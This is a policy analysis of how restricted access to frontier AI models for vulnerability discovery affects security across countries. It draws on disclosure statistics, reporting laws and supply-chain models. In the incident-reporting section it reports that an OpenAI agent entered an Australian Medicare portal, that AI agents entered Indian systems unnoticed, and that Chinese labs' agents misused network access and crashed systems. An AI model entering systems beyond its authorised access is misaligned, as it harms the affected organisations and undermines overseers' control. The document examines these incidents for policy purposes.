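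Swire, in *AI such as Mythos Preview raises the urgency of cross-border flows*, argues that these limits now do more harm because attacks come faster. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body he cites, the average time between the discovery of a flaw and a confirmed attack fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23.2 days in 2025, and a working exploit now appears about 20 hours after discovery. The 20-hour figure seems to measure when an exploit exists, not when a criminal uses it, so the fall is probably less steep than it looks. Even so, an attack could easily be over before a week-long legal review ends.

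Swire's research found that limits on cross-border data transfers would hurt 13 of 14 key controls in a widely used security standard. The finding rests on an analysis of how the controls work, and the research did not count attacks that succeeded because of a localisation law. Swire also practises at a law firm and has written on the subject with an executive at CrowdStrike, whose business depends on pooling data from many countries.

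The firm protecting the clinic can still share the fingerprint of a malicious file or the address of the attacker's server without sending patients' names or whole logs, so localisation tends to narrow and slow sharing more than stop it. But the details the firm holds back are often the ones analysts need to recognise a new kind of attack, when nobody yet knows which file or server to look for. Swire proposes an explicit exception for security data shared among aligned countries, which would help the clinic more than the hospital in Shanghai.

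Domestic law can cause similar trouble. The American law that encourages companies to share threat data with one another and with the government was due to expire in September 2026 unless Congress renewed it.

### Separate databases, shared numbers

When several countries run vulnerability databases, defenders can mostly still tell which entries describe the same flaw, because the databases keep the common CVE number. For example, GCVE's *CVE-2025-39841* (2025), an entry for a Linux flaw in a separate database, gives the flaw a second identifier, GCVE-0-2025-39841, which contains the original's year and number. A hospital's scanner can match the two automatically.

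The greater danger is that a flaw gets its CVE number late or not at all. AI may make this more frequent simply by increasing the number of flaws. China's 360 Security Technology, which built its own tool after American companies kept theirs from China, claimed in June that the tool had found 3,432 vulnerabilities. Chinese authorities had confirmed only 105 of them, and AsiaOne's *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), a Reuters report, notes that Reuters could not verify the claims. If all 3,432 were real and about 6% appeared only in the Chinese database, as in Mosk's sample, roughly 200 would have no CVE number. Xinhua's *China accelerates AI agent governance amid emerging security risks* gives firmer evidence of the volume, reporting that a national database recorded 111 flaws connected with a single AI agent, OpenClaw, in two weeks of April.

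A shared number does not solve the separate problem of state control over publication dates. Z.ai used to publish its own list of flaws found by GLM-5.3, which it said were already public. Colville reports in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that the company removed the list and will publish future findings through state databases. Foreign defenders can read what those databases publish, but they cannot tell which flaws are still awaiting publication. China's 2021 rules also forbid publishing flaws during major national events without approval from the Ministry of Public Security. According to The Record, the security firm Recorded Future found in 2017 and 2018 that the Ministry of State Security had delayed the listing of important flaws and altered some details. That research predates the current rules, but it is a good reason to check publication dates as well as numbers.

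### Securing and testing the models

Rules for AI models are newer than those for software flaws, so governments have had less time to align them. These newer rules address the danger that a model will help an attacker and the danger that someone will steal its weights.

| Standard | Who applies it | Can outsiders read the threshold? | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US covered-model review | The director of the NSA | No, it is classified | The developer can give the government an early preview |
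| EU duties for systemic risk | The European Commission | Yes | The provider must reduce the risk of cyber attacks and protect the model from theft |
| OpenAI's risk framework | OpenAI | Yes | The company decides which safeguards and access limits to apply |

A developer can satisfy all of these at once, so they mostly differ rather than conflict. However, their levels do not correspond. When OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber security, European officials learn the company's view of its model but not whether the model is safe from theft. The developer of a model below the secret American threshold may still have duties in Europe. American policy is also hard to plan around. Nayyar (2026), in *'It is a Riddle, Wrapped in a Mystery, inside an Enigma'*, notes that the US government did not consult its closest allies before imposing the June export controls.

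Protecting model weights can conflict with testing models. A serious test sometimes needs deep access, and the Commission can ask for the weights. Each extra copy of the weights is another target for thieves, so a developer with ten inspectors might reasonably insist that they all work on its own servers. An inspector would then have to trust a machine run by the company under inspection. The EU can stop the provider from logging the test, which helps keep the test secret but does not prove that the model on the server is the one customers use.

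Two authorities could avoid much of the repetition by sharing one test. They would have to test the same version of the model, since one product name can cover different levels of capability, as Mythos Preview's did. They would also need results with the safeguards on and off, which one long session could produce if they agreed on the plan in advance.

Singapore and South Korea already do something like this for smart home devices. Since January 2025, each has accepted the other's security labels, and Evans and Noro explain that a basic Korean certificate meets the third level of Singapore's scheme. Manufacturers don't have to pay for a second round of tests. The arrangement depends on published levels that each side can compare. The United States could not offer Britain or the EU the same arrangement for frontier models while its threshold stayed secret, because a foreign laboratory cannot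 design a test for a standard it is not allowed to read.

Politics can also keep an authority from accepting a sound test. In Global Times' *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack*, the Chinese official Wang Lihong accuses some countries of producing misleading test reports to discredit foreign models. She names no report, but the American government has published several unflattering tests of Chinese models while competing with their developers. Beijing is unlikely to accept such a test as meeting its own requirements, even if the method is careful.

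For now, authorities can more realistically share evidence than decisions. Britain and the United States did this when they published one set of results for Kimi K3. An EU official could use the same measurements to judge whether a model poses a systemic risk, and an American official could use them to decide on an export licence, even if the two reached different conclusions. Both would need the raw results, the version tested and a record of which safeguards were active, because a verdict of "safe" or "covered" doesn't show how the testers reached it.

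### An intrusion in Australia

Incident-reporting laws are mostly written on the assumption that the victim of an attack, or the maker of the faulty product, will be the first to know. That assumption can fail when an AI agent is involved. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found out in August, but the Australian government did not learn of it until 10 September, at least ten weeks after the access and 10 to 40 days after OpenAI did.

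If OpenAI had been required to report the intrusion within 72 hours of learning of it, Australia would have known by 3 September at the latest. But the laws that set such deadlines do not fit the case well. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act concerns the security of a manufacturer's own product, and here the product had entered someone else's system. Even if the Act applied, the report would go to European response teams. China's vulnerability rules deal with flaws in products. CIRCIA was written for American infrastructure operators reporting attacks on themselves, which they can do only if they notice the attacks.

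The Australian case was probably not unique. According to The Tribune, an advisory from India's national response team found that AI agents had entered Indian systems without the affected organisations' knowledge. India requires organisations to report incidents within six hours, one of the shortest deadlines anywhere, but they can't report an attack they don't know about, whatever the deadline.

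Public disclosure does not reliably fill the gap. Colville points out that no comprehensive federal rule guarantees that American developers will tell the public about such incidents, although OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several of theirs despite weak legal oversight. China has required reports of serious incidents to its authorities since 2025 but does not require public disclosure. The technical papers from Chinese laboratories that Colville examined describe agents misusing network access and crashing internal systems, but none reports an agent causing an incident in an outside organisation's systems. The laboratories may have had no such incidents, or they may not have reported them.

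Developers can have good reasons for some delay. A developer has to establish which system its agent entered and what the agent did there, and a hasty warning to the wrong ministry could waste time or reveal an unpatched flaw. The EU addresses the same difficulty with staged reporting, which requires a brief warning first and the details later. Under a similar duty for companies that run agents, OpenAI could have sent Australia a short notice in August and finished its investigation afterwards. The notice would have to go to the country where the intrusion happened, which a purely domestic reporting law does not ensure.

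### Does duplication weaken security?

Duplicate reporting is the most common complaint about cyber regulation. In one of Evans and Noro's examples, a European bank that suffers a breach could have to notify its financial supervisor within 4 hours of classifying the incident as major, warn the national response team within 24 hours, and notify the data protection authority within 72 hours. A company operating in several EU countries may also have to follow up to 27 national versions of NIS2, the directive on the security of essential services.

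One could reply that this costs money but does not by itself make anyone less secure. The bank can obey all three rules, and each authority needs the information for a different purpose: keeping payments running, warning other targets and protecting customers' data. A second report may reveal something the first authority missed. Filling in the forms takes time, but a large bank can hire people to do it while its engineers deal with the attack.

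Evans and Noro also argue that duplication takes scarce specialists away from defence, introduces errors as staff copy the same facts into different forms, and discourages small firms from reporting at all. This is plausible, particularly since more than half of European companies had trouble finding suitable cyber security staff in 2024. But the paper does not compare how quickly companies repair flaws under one reporting rule and under several. It cites a British survey in which roughly two-thirds of businesses that suffered a breach told no outside body, but the survey does not show that overlapping rules were the reason. The paper also draws on a workshop that included industry leaders, and it was supported by Microsoft, which has to file many such reports.

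The reply is much less convincing for a small manufacturer. If the router maker has only one security engineer, she has to write the patch and also send the early warning on the first day of an attack. The EU's platform accepts reports only through a web form, and she may have to file again if she sends the report to the wrong national team. Even here, the harm comes from losing a few hours, most of which a shorter form could save.

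The reply also addresses only duplication. It does not apply to a researcher in China who is not allowed to warn a foreign coordinator, or to an analyst who cannot see logs from another country, because neither can solve the problem by filing another report. Komaitis (2026), in *Cybersecurity Will Swallow Digital Policy in the AI Age*, argues more broadly that security depends more on shared standards and information than on any one state's control. His essay draws on the internet's history rather than on measurements, but it fits these two cases better than the bank with three forms.

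Evans and Noro support common deadlines and mention a proposal to make 72 hours the standard across several EU laws, including the Cyber Resilience Act. That would spare companies some work, but it could also give the router maker three days, instead of one, to tell European authorities that attackers are already using the flaw.

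## Who is better protected: evidence from restricted access

Access to a frontier model affects how many flaws a software maker finds, whereas reporting rules affect who hears about a flaw afterwards. Researchers can measure the effect of access through Project Glasswing, because Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a small group of large American companies while its terms excluded every company in China and Russia. A November 2026 working paper by Mosk, of Queen Mary University of London, compares the two groups before and after the launch.

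### How the comparison works

The main sample runs from October 2025 to September 2026, six months on either side of the launch. For each month, Mosk counts the flaws that became public in the products of thirteen companies with access (the launch partners and IBM) and in those of 267 Chinese companies, including Huawei, Lenovo and the router makers Tenda and TOTOLINK.

A plain before-and-after count would exaggerate the effect of Mythos, because disclosures were rising across the industry. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, reports that the monthly total doubled in 2026. Mosk therefore uses a difference-in-differences design, which measures how much faster disclosures grew in the group with access than in the group without. In a hypothetical example, a company with access goes from 20 flaws a month to 60, and one without goes from 10 to 15. The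 first tripled its disclosures while the second raised them by half, so the estimated effect of access is a doubling (3 ÷ 1.5).

The formula behind the main estimate is:

log(1 + N) = company effect + month effect + β × access

N is the number of flaws a company discloses in a month. The company effect accounts for lasting differences between companies, such as Microsoft's size, and the month effect accounts for changes that affected all companies at once. β measures how much more disclosures grew at companies with access than at those without it.

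The method works only if both groups would have grown at the same proportional rate without Glasswing. Nobody can observe that, but the earlier data give it some support. The two groups did not diverge significantly in the months before the partners got the model, and when Mosk tested a false launch date a year before the real one, he found no effect.

Russian companies add almost nothing to the comparison. Few of them publish flaws through the CVE system, and the nine in the sample disclosed only 10 flaws in the whole period.

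### What the companies with access found

Mosk estimates β at 0.784, which means that companies with access more than doubled their disclosures relative to the Chinese companies (e^0.784 ≈ 2.2). Companies with access had averaged 29 flaws a month each, so the increase is about 36 more per company per month.

The extra flaws were at least as serious as the earlier ones. The number of high-impact flaws (capable of more damage than the median flaw) rose to about two and a half times its former level. The number that an attacker could exploit over the internet without a password roughly doubled. Missing permission checks and similar faults rose about as much as the memory errors that AI finds most easily.

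The average combines companies with very different results. Google went from 70 flaws a month before the launch to 671 between June and September, and Microsoft went from about 100 to 592. The Linux Foundation stayed at about 9 a month, and JPMorganChase had no flaws in the data.

The median time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22. This suggests that the companies were not just clearing out old reports, since a backlog would have produced long waits. It is decent evidence but not proof, because a company can wait to reserve a number until it has a fix ready.

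The companies also kept up with repairs, as far as public data can show. Mosk found that Glasswing companies did not become slower at fixing flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and passes them to vendors. The data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributions such as Debian and Ubuntu, whose security teams did not have Mythos, still passed on fixes for flaws in the Glasswing companies' products in a median of one day.

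Both tests cover only flaws that someone fixed and disclosed. Anthropic claimed that its partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws within a month, most of them still unpublished. Mosk's estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month across all thirteen companies. Even if many of the 10,000 turn out to be duplicates or minor, there may be a large backlog of unrepaired flaws that neither test can detect.

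### Where the outside researchers went

Independent bug-bounty researchers did not get access to Mythos, but some of them now had to compete with it. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers and teams who had found at least one flaw published in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on Glasswing companies' code reported 57% fewer flaws there than researchers with no such exposure. They reported about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese vendors' code, and were as likely as before to report something in a given month.

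Mosk attributes the fall to the companies' own AI-assisted searches, which made it less rewarding for researchers to look in the same places. A researcher who spends a week on a browser may earn nothing if its maker has already found the flaw, so she turns to a product whose maker has no such tool. Part of the fall may have other causes, because these researchers' output on Glasswing code was already declining gradually during 2025.

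The effect was smaller than the percentage makes it sound. Among the 981 researchers who had done most of their work on Glasswing code, it was about one fewer flaw per person every two years, or roughly 40 fewer a month in total. That is less than a tenth of the companies' extra disclosures. The shift still helps some people who never had access to Mythos, because when a researcher finds a flaw in a smaller vendor's router, its customers can get it fixed.

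As these researchers moved away, total outside reports to the Glasswing companies roughly tripled, mostly because of people who had no credited flaws in 2024. This complicates the main result. The companies' own teams went from about 4 credited finds a month each to 32, which is the most direct evidence that Mythos helped, but those finds make up only about a third of the increase. Outsiders account for about two-fifths, by the averages in Mosk's tables, and the rest have no named finder. Mosk does not report which tools the newcomers used. If many of them used public AI models, some of the doubling came from tools that were also available to companies outside Glasswing.

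### Fewer attacks, or just more flaws?

The study found that before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing companies' flaws within a month of publication. After the launch, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two-thirds, relative to Chinese companies. The chance that a flaw was a zero-day fell by about 70%.

These shares can fall simply because their denominators grew. Before the launch, the thirteen companies together disclosed about 380 flaws a month, and attackers exploited about 6.5 of them within three months, or 1.7%. If disclosures double to 760 and attackers still exploit 6.5, the share falls below 0.9%, even though customers suffer just as many attacks. This is close to what happened, as Mosk found no significant change in the number of exploited flaws or of zero-days. The zero-day share would fall almost automatically, because a company that finds a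 flaw by scanning its own code has usually not learned of it from an attack.

Mosk calls the decline in the exploited share "suggestive rather than established". Measured over three months, the fall relative to Chinese companies was smaller and no longer statistically significant. The first public evidence that attackers have exploited a flaw also appears later for Chinese products, at a median of 175 days after publication, compared with the day of publication for Glasswing companies. A one-month window therefore misses most attacks on Chinese products.

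Publishing so many more flaws did not cause a surge of attacks on them. The data are too sparse to rule out a moderate change in either direction, but they do rule out a doubling. Attackers did get more material to work with, as the number of Glasswing flaws with public exploit code rose by about two-thirds relative to other large non-Chinese companies. Before the launch, attackers had already developed most of the zero-days they used between April and September, so any fall in zero-days would probably take longer to appear.

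A separate count by the security firm VulnCheck gives a similar result. Joos (2026) reports in *AI finds plenty of security flaws* that VulnCheck traced 1,061 flaws published in the first half of 2026 to AI-assisted discovery and found confirmed attacks on 14 of them (1.3%), about the usual rate for all flaws. VulnCheck linked only 126 published flaws to Glasswing, and attackers had used one of them.

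VulnCheck's count of 126 is far below what Mosk's estimate implies for the same months. The count may miss many of Mythos's finds because public records often omit who found a flaw and how. But the difference could also arise if Mosk's estimate includes flaws that people found by other means.

### How much of the gap is due to Mythos?

The size of the effect depends a good deal on the comparison. The percentages below come from the coefficients in Mosk's tables or from his summary of them.

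| Comparison | Estimated rise in disclosures with access |
|---|---|
| All 267 Chinese companies | About 120% |
| Only the 27 largest or best-known Chinese companies | About 90% |
| Chinese companies, with more weight on vendors that disclose many flaws | About 210% |
| Chinese companies, with a separate effect from February 2026 | About 63% |
| 26 large non-Chinese companies, up to May 2026 | About 40% |

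Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, a public model, in February, two months before Glasswing, and Chinese companies could not use it either. In the fourth row, Mosk allows for a shift in the Glasswing companies' disclosures from February onwards, and the part he attributes to Mythos falls by more than a third. This version probably understates Mythos's effect, because the partners were already using Mythos in March. Still, the headline figure seems to mix the effect of one restricted model with that of American models in general.

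The comparison with the 26 non-Chinese companies, which include Oracle, Intel and several banks, avoids that problem because these companies could use public American models. The estimate of 40% is less certain statistically, and it covers only two months of access. Mosk had to end the comparison in May because some of these companies may have joined Glasswing in June. Oracle's disclosures then rose from 67 a month to 719, but Anthropic has not named the June participants, so outsiders cannot tell whether Mythos caused the increase.

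The 40% figure is more relevant to a bank in Frankfurt that uses public American models but cannot get a restricted one, while a company in Shenzhen that can use neither is closer to the 120% figure.

China's disclosure rules are another possible source of error. If Beijing had started to hold back flaws after April, Chinese disclosures would have fallen and access to Mythos would look more valuable than it was. But Mosk found that Chinese vendors published more of their own flaws after the launch, about 62 a month compared with 46 before, and that the share released through independent issuers hardly changed. He acknowledges that no public data could reveal flaws that the authorities kept out of every database.

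Anthropic also chose participants with big security teams and a lot of widely used code, and it gave them usage credits as well as the model. The results therefore show what Mythos did for companies like Microsoft and Google, and a router maker with one security engineer might get much less from it.

A count of disclosed flaws also does not show how many remain. Removing 36 extra flaws a month makes a company much safer if its products contained a few hundred, but hardly safer if they contained a hundred thousand. Other evidence can confirm the surge in disclosures, but not how many flaws are left. Epoch AI counted about 1,500 high-severity and critical flaws from 21 organisations in June, more than 3.5 times the previous monthly record, according to The Decoder's *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting for bugs*. That count has no comparison group, and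 OpenAI's Daybreak programme probably contributed to it.

The paper has a single author and has not been peer reviewed, and other researchers have had little time to test it. Its inference from so few companies is careful, and the effect remains large when any one of the thirteen is dropped. But it would be a mistake to treat "more than doubled" as the effect of Mythos alone.

### The protected vendor and the protected user

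Mosk concludes that restricted access creates an asymmetry in software security "between firms in different countries". Because those firms sell their products abroad, the asymmetry among their customers depends on which products they use rather than which country they are in.

When Microsoft uses Mythos to find a flaw in Windows, a hospital in Shanghai gets the same patch as a hospital in Chicago, even though no Chinese company may use the model. A clinic in Ohio with a TOTOLINK router gets no comparable benefit, because the router's maker could not use Mythos. The clinic's own country has the model, and the clinic might even work with a security firm that has it, but normally only the manufacturer can change the router's software.

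Attackers already exploit flaws in Chinese vendors' products, mostly in routers and cameras, which criminals infect and link into large networks. About 1.6% of the Chinese flaws published between January 2024 and March 2026 had been exploited by late October, a similar rate to that of other vendors outside Glasswing. Five companies account for about two-thirds of the Chinese flaws in Mosk's sample, and three of them, Tenda, TOTOLINK and TP-Link, make routers.

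Customers of Chinese vendors did not become worse off in absolute terms, at least by this measure. Monthly disclosures for Chinese products rose from about 157 to 193, and independent researchers found more flaws in them than before. Open-source code also spreads the benefit. If a Glasswing partner repairs an open-source component used in the Chinese router, the manufacturer can include the fix in its next update, but the clinic still depends on the manufacturer to issue one.

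Mosk has no data on whether users install the patches, and other evidence is discouraging. *EU cyber scores look healthy* (Zorz, 2026) reports an ENISA survey in which 45% of IT service providers took more than three months to patch critical systems. According to VulnCheck, half of all exploited flaws now have a confirmed attack within 80 days of disclosure, down from 120 a year earlier. The two figures cover different populations, but together they suggest that many customers of those providers remain exposed when attacks begin.

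A surge in disclosures can even harm such customers. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Raises the Bar on Vulnerability Awareness and Secure-by-Design Software* quotes Paul Chichester, director of operations at Britain's NCSC, as saying that finding more vulnerabilities "may harm some", such as organisations without several layers of defence. He expected vendors eventually to use AI to remove flaws from their products. Mosk's finding that attacks did not surge is somewhat reassuring in the meantime, but it covers at most three months after each disclosure, and slow patchers stay exposed for longer.

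### Public bodies with access

Government agencies with access have also produced useful results, though nobody has measured them against a comparison group. British government departments found more than 400 vulnerabilities when they tested frontier models in a series of hackathons (Muncaster, 2026, *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons*).

In November, ENISA and CERT-EU, which protects the EU's own institutions, published a joint review of 27 software projects. OpenAI reports that the agencies used several frontier models, including OpenAI's own through Daybreak. The software's maintainers assessed 88 of the potential flaws and confirmed about 84 (95%) as genuine.

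The 95% rate is very good, since false alarms are a common complaint about automated tools. But OpenAI has an interest in the result, and its summary omits how many potential flaws the models flagged. If the agencies discarded weak findings before they contacted the maintainers, the rate reflects their staff's judgement as well as the models' accuracy. It also covers all the models together, so it can't show whether restricted models did better than public ones.

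A flaw ENISA found in Vulnerability-Lookup, an open-source program for tracking vulnerabilities, gives a better idea of what the models can do. According to Clubic's *L'ENISA, l'agence de cybersécurité européenne, s'appuie sur OpenAI pour combler ses vulnérabilités*, the program did not check whether someone had already used an account-recovery link, so an attacker could potentially reuse one to reset the password and take over the account. The flaw, a logic fault rather than a memory error, scored 8.8 out of 10 for severity. ENISA found three other flaws in the same analysis, and all four now have fixes.

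ENISA spent months requesting OpenAI's models before receiving them in July. If it had received them in April, it might have found the recovery-link flaw three months sooner. That is a modest but concrete disadvantage of waiting, though there is no sign that anyone used the flaw in the meantime.

Good results are also possible without restricted models. CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* points out that an automated system from the security company AISLE discovered all 12 flaws in a January 2026 release of OpenSSL, a heavily audited encryption library. This was before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. However, AISLE needed specialists who could build such a system, and a lack of specialists is a different barrier from a developer's refusal to grant access.

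### Organisations that cannot use the tools

For a small organisation, the price of a model may be less of an obstacle than a shortage of people to act on its findings. The security company Forescout tested 50 AI models in 2026 and found that all could complete basic vulnerability research, whereas 55% of models had failed a year earlier. Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research* reports that the open model DeepSeek 3.2 completed the basic tasks for less than $0.70 in total. At Mythos Preview's price, 50 million input tokens alone would cost $1,250.

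Forescout's researchers also used commercially available models to find four unknown flaws in OpenNDS, a widely used program. One was in code they had already checked by hand. Forescout conceded that such models may not match Mythos in scale, speed or quality. Its researchers also know how to test a suspected flaw, whereas a clinic's receptionist with the same model and a list of forty possible faults would not know which were real or what to do about them.

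Volunteers who maintain open-source software have the skill but often lack the time. SiliconANGLE's *AI-generated bug reports are turning into a nightmare for open-source maintainers* (2026) described in March how AI tools were flooding important projects with reports. Even genuine reports add to the burden, because each one needs a repair, and repairs can fall far behind. *Issues found*, a public tally by the security firm Trail of Bits, lists 2,036 potential bugs that the firm's initiative reported across 70 open-source codebases. Maintainers had accepted fixes for 466 of them, and another 213 had a proposed fix awaiting a decision. The other 1,357 had neither, although some of those reports had been closed during triage.

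The same tools can also lighten maintainers' work. OpenSSF's *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (2026) argues that AI has become good enough at analysing code and planning repairs to help maintainers with few resources, but warns that it is not foolproof. This is an expert judgement, and it is not backed by a measured effect. It is plausible for maintainers who receive a proposed patch with each report, but less so for those who receive only the report.

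Small organisations that only use software can benefit from Glasswing without having a model or a security researcher. A clinic whose computers update automatically, for example, gets Microsoft's repairs without doing anything. Equipment that cannot update is harder to protect. In July, ENISA (2026) listed concerns from the organisations it had consulted, including products that no longer receive support and more frequent patches that interrupt services. A hospital that has to shut down a scanner for each patch may reasonably delay some of them. These concerns were not measured, but they show why more patches do not help every user equally.

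Such organisations may also have less time than ENISA assumed. In its July paper, ENISA expected open-weight models to reach a similar level of capability within 9 to 12 months, according to CISO Community (2026), but GLM-5.3 came close at exploit writing within two months.

There is even less evidence on low-income countries. Modern Diplomacy's *Claude Mythos and the Global South's AI Governance Dilemma* argues that early warnings and the ability to test models are concentrated in a few countries, so others have to prepare with less information and less time. It adds that weaker public institutions and digital infrastructure may expose those countries to harm first. The argument is reasonable, but the article is an opinion piece with no figures on flaws, patches or attacks. Mosk's data cannot show how low-income countries are affected either, because they classify each flaw by the company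 that made the product, not by the countries where people use it.

Known attacks suggest that many poorer countries would gain more from basic security than from access to a restricted model. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the AI-assisted campaigns seen so far relied on familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services. They also cite an NCSC estimate from March that a full AI attempt at a simulated attack on a company cost about £65. At that price, a small ministry can no longer assume that attackers will consider it too unimportant to target. A ministry that runs a supported version of Windows and installs the updates gets the same fixes as one in Washington, but Microsoft's access to Mythos may not help a ministry running a version that Microsoft no longer supports.

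## Whether uneven protection makes everyone less secure

A ministry that runs an unsupported version of Windows endangers mainly itself, until an attacker uses its network to reach someone else. This possibility is the basis of an argument that restricted access to frontier models harms even the organisations that have it:

1. Organisations in different countries share software and suppliers.
2. Some of them lack the best defensive tools.
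3. Attackers get similar tools before those organisations catch up.
4. Breaches at those organisations spread to others.
5. Restricted access therefore raises the risk even for those who have it.

### Shared software and unequal tools

Financial authorities have examined these claims closely, because attackers often target banks and a failure at one bank can affect others. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors dangers to the EU's financial system as a whole, finds in *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) that banks often run the same or very similar technology, so one flaw in a popular product could let attackers into many of them at about the same time. Many EU financial firms must keep a register of their technology suppliers, but the registers may miss open-source components and the suppliers' own suppliers,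 so a bank may not know which weaknesses it shares with others.

Organisations without access to frontier AI also receive fixes to the software they share with organisations that have it. *A Mythos moment?*, a Bank for International Settlements bulletin (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), reports that monthly security fixes for the Firefox browser rose sixfold after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Using the same software as better-equipped organisations can therefore make a bank safer, provided it installs updates promptly.

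In early June, Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) described most of the world as excluded from the strongest cyber models. Developers have since given more organisations access, but access would not remove the fixed costs that put small organisations at a disadvantage. The ESRB points out that a small bank faces some of the same fixed costs as a large one, including software licences, specialist staff and dealings with regulators.

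Attackers can already afford capable tools. Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that a full attack on a network costs $5,000 to $10,000 with Mythos Preview, about a fifth of that with GPT-5.5, and as little as $50 to $100 with cheaper models such as DeepSeek. AISI's own estimates of the cost of an attempt were much lower, so these figures may be too high, but even $10,000 would not deter a serious criminal group. The cheaper models are weaker, but the best open-weight ones are only months behind.

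Attackers can also adopt new tools faster than defenders. A criminal can try a new model the day they get it, while a bank has to test each change and keep its services running. For this reason the ESRB expects attackers to have the advantage in the short to medium term, though it thinks defenders will probably gain more in the long run. There is some evidence against the short-term forecast. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in March Britain's NCSC found attacks by AI models noisy and fairly easy to detect. That finding predates Mythos Preview, and AISI's later tests cannot show whether newer models are harder to detect, because the test networks were unmonitored.

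### How a breach spreads

In June 2017, attackers hid malicious code in an update to M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many companies used to file taxes in Ukraine. The code, later called NotPetya, spread from companies' Ukrainian offices to their networks in other countries and halted many of the shipping company Maersk's operations. Chatham House, which attributes the attack to a Russia-backed group, repeats a description of it as the "most devastating cyberattack in history".

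Three months before the NotPetya attack, Microsoft had released a patch for the main Windows flaw it used. But NotPetya also stole passwords from infected computers and used them to enter patched ones, so a company could update nearly all its machines and still lose most of them. WannaCry had used the same flaw a few weeks before NotPetya, but it didn't steal passwords. It hit more than 200,000 systems and disrupted hospitals across England, but patched computers were largely safe.

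The comparison suggests that a weak organisation most endangers a strong one when the attacker arrives through something the strong one trusts, such as a supplier's update or a valid password. A company could use Mythos to remove every flaw from its own code and still install a compromised update. Neither attack used AI, so they are evidence of how harm spreads, but not of the effects of restricting access to AI.

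In finance, a breach can do harm far beyond the network where it happens. If a clearing house, which settles trades between banks, stops working, even a bank with excellent security cannot complete its trades. The ESRB considers such infrastructure especially vulnerable because banks cannot easily replace it. A breach can also make customers lose confidence in other institutions. In one of the ESRB's hypothetical scenarios, criminals attack smaller banks and cryptocurrency companies, and worried customers move their deposits to larger banks. The larger banks gain business, at least at first, so weak protection elsewhere would not harm every well-protected institution.

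When many organisations depend on the same supplier, one mistake can disrupt them all. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. The ESRB cites estimates that it cost the Fortune 500 companies alone more than $5 billion. Organisations that respond to AI-driven attacks by installing every update immediately risk similar failures, because they have less time to catch a bad one.

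The Financial Stability Board (2026), which the G20 created after the 2008 crisis, made frontier AI a prominent part of its August letter to finance ministers. The Record's *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* reports that the board's chair, Andrew Bailey, told financial institutions and technology providers to prepare for disruption at several firms at once. Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* reports that he was particularly worried about the sector's reliance on a few outside suppliers. Bodies like this exist to prepare for bad outcomes, and their warnings are informed judgements about what could happen. They have not measured an increase in system-wide failures caused by unequal access.

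### A chain of ten suppliers

An example with invented numbers can test whether breaches that spread increase the risk for everyone. Suppose a hospital in Lisbon depends on ten suppliers, and a breach at any one of them would interrupt the hospital's work. Each supplier has a 2% chance of a breach this year, independent of the others. The chance that none is breached is 0.98^10, or about 81.7%, so the chance of at least one breach is about 18.3%.

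Seven of the suppliers now get a restricted model, which halves each one's risk to 1%. The chance of at least one breach falls to 12.3% (1 − 0.99^7 × 0.98^3), so the hospital is safer even though its suppliers are less equally protected. If attackers then turn to the other three and raise each one's risk to 5%, the chance of a breach rises to 20.1% (1 − 0.99^7 × 0.95^3), which is worse than before anyone had the model.

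| Situation | Risk at each of seven suppliers | Risk at each of three suppliers | Chance of at least one breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has the model | 2% | 2% | 18.3% |
| Seven have it | 1% | 2% | 12.3% |
| Seven have it and attackers turn to the other three | 1% | 5% | 20.1% |
| All ten have it | 1% | 1% | 9.6% |

The harm here comes from redirection. Without it, uneven protection would only mean that the hospital misses the further improvement, from 12.3% to 9.6%, that it would get if all ten suppliers had the model.

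Modest redirection would not make the hospital worse off. Even if every breach that the seven suppliers avoided happened at the other three instead, the risk at each of the three would rise to about 4.3%, and the overall chance of a breach would be 18.4%, almost the same as before. The hospital ends up clearly worse off only if attackers succeed more often against the weaker suppliers than they used to against the stronger ones. This could happen, since the effort needed to break into one well-defended company might be enough to break into two or three poorly defended ones.

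The effect of restricted access also depends on why the three weaker suppliers face a 5% risk. Suppose attackers' tools improve everywhere, so that without the model all ten suppliers would face a 5% risk. The chance of at least one breach would then be 40.1%. If seven suppliers have the model and stay at 1%, the chance is again 20.1%, but in this case restricted access has halved it. The three weaker suppliers face the same risk in both cases, so blaming restricted access for their higher risk requires showing that attackers chose them because the others had become harder to attack.

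### Have attackers changed targets?

Some attackers can change targets more easily than others. Aldasoro and colleagues distinguish criminals who want money from states that want secrets or disruption. A ransomware gang can move to an easier victim, whereas a spy who wants one ministry's files cannot, although he may try to get in through its suppliers.

The ESRB describes one way that protecting some organisations could expose others. It reports that current models can turn a new patch into a working attack on unpatched software in well under a day. If companies with access release more patches, organisations that are slow to install them could therefore face more attacks. So far, however, Mosk has found no surge in attacks on the extra flaws that Glasswing companies disclosed. The ESRB also describes criminals turning to small banks, but only as an illustration, and it gives no probability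 for this scenario.

Mosk's figures also provide a test of whether attackers switched targets. If they had moved from Glasswing companies' products to Chinese ones, the number of exploited flaws should have fallen in the first group relative to the second, but he found no significant change. The test is weak because the data are sparse, and it would miss a criminal who switched from a large bank to a small one running the same software.

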